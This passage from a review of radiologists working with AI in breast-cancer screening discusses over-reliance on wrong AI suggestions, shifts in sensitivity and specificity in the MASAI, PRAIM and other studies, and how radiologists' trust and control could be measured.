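| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but even the very experienced were wrong more often than right. This is a strong case of over-reliance, though the setting probably encouraged it. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the system, and 30% of the suggestions after that were wrong. The study also counted a rating one step off as an error, even when the woman would get the same follow-up tests.

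People can also reject an AI's wrong suggestion when they assess a case but still follow it when they decide on care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on simulated breast cases. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's treatment or follow-up to match the AI in 19.4% of cases, which a study that recorded only the category would miss.

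Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show that an AI can also make radiologists less cautious. Three radiologists assessed 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and assessed them again with AI six weeks later. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found the first time and found 16 they had missed.

The unusual mix of cases explains much of this. When radiologists read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity was 98%. The study's readers probably noticed how common cancer was and began flagging more cases. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, so its output moved the readers back towards normal practice.

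One reader changed 41% of their positive assessments to negative after seeing the AI's output, while the two who shared the other reading position changed 21%. The paper is inconsistent about which of them had more experience, so we can't conclude from this difference whether experience protects against the AI's influence.

MASAI's designers wanted this kind of influence. They showed radiologists the scores to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk mammograms and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The results suggest that this worked, or at least did little harm. But the trial tested scores, marks and single reading together, so the effect of the scores can't be separated from the rest. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe.

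### Trust, control and explanations in screening

The published results of MASAI and PRAIM describe in detail what radiologists did but include almost nothing about how they experienced it. Radiologists in MASAI were instructed to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they clearly exercised control. It is not known whether they felt in control, or whether it bothered them to read most mammograms without a colleague's second opinion.

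Hernström and colleagues suggest that the results may have improved because radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned which recalled women had cancer. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. But the researchers didn't report a measure of trust, and a change of this size could easily be chance.

The marks and warnings are also a simple kind of explanation, because they show which part of the image the AI flagged as suspicious. A radiologist can check a mark against the image, much as people in the maze experiments could check a highlighted route. In both studies, radiologists read the images before seeing the marks. The long reading times for safety-net cases in PRAIM suggest that radiologists took the warnings seriously, but these cases were also harder.

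Neither study reports how long radiologists looked at a mark or why they rejected a warning. A screening programme could find out by occasionally adding old mammograms with known outcomes to the work list, putting marks in the wrong place on some of them, and asking radiologists afterwards why they accepted or rejected each mark. This would not affect any woman's care, because the outcomes are already known.
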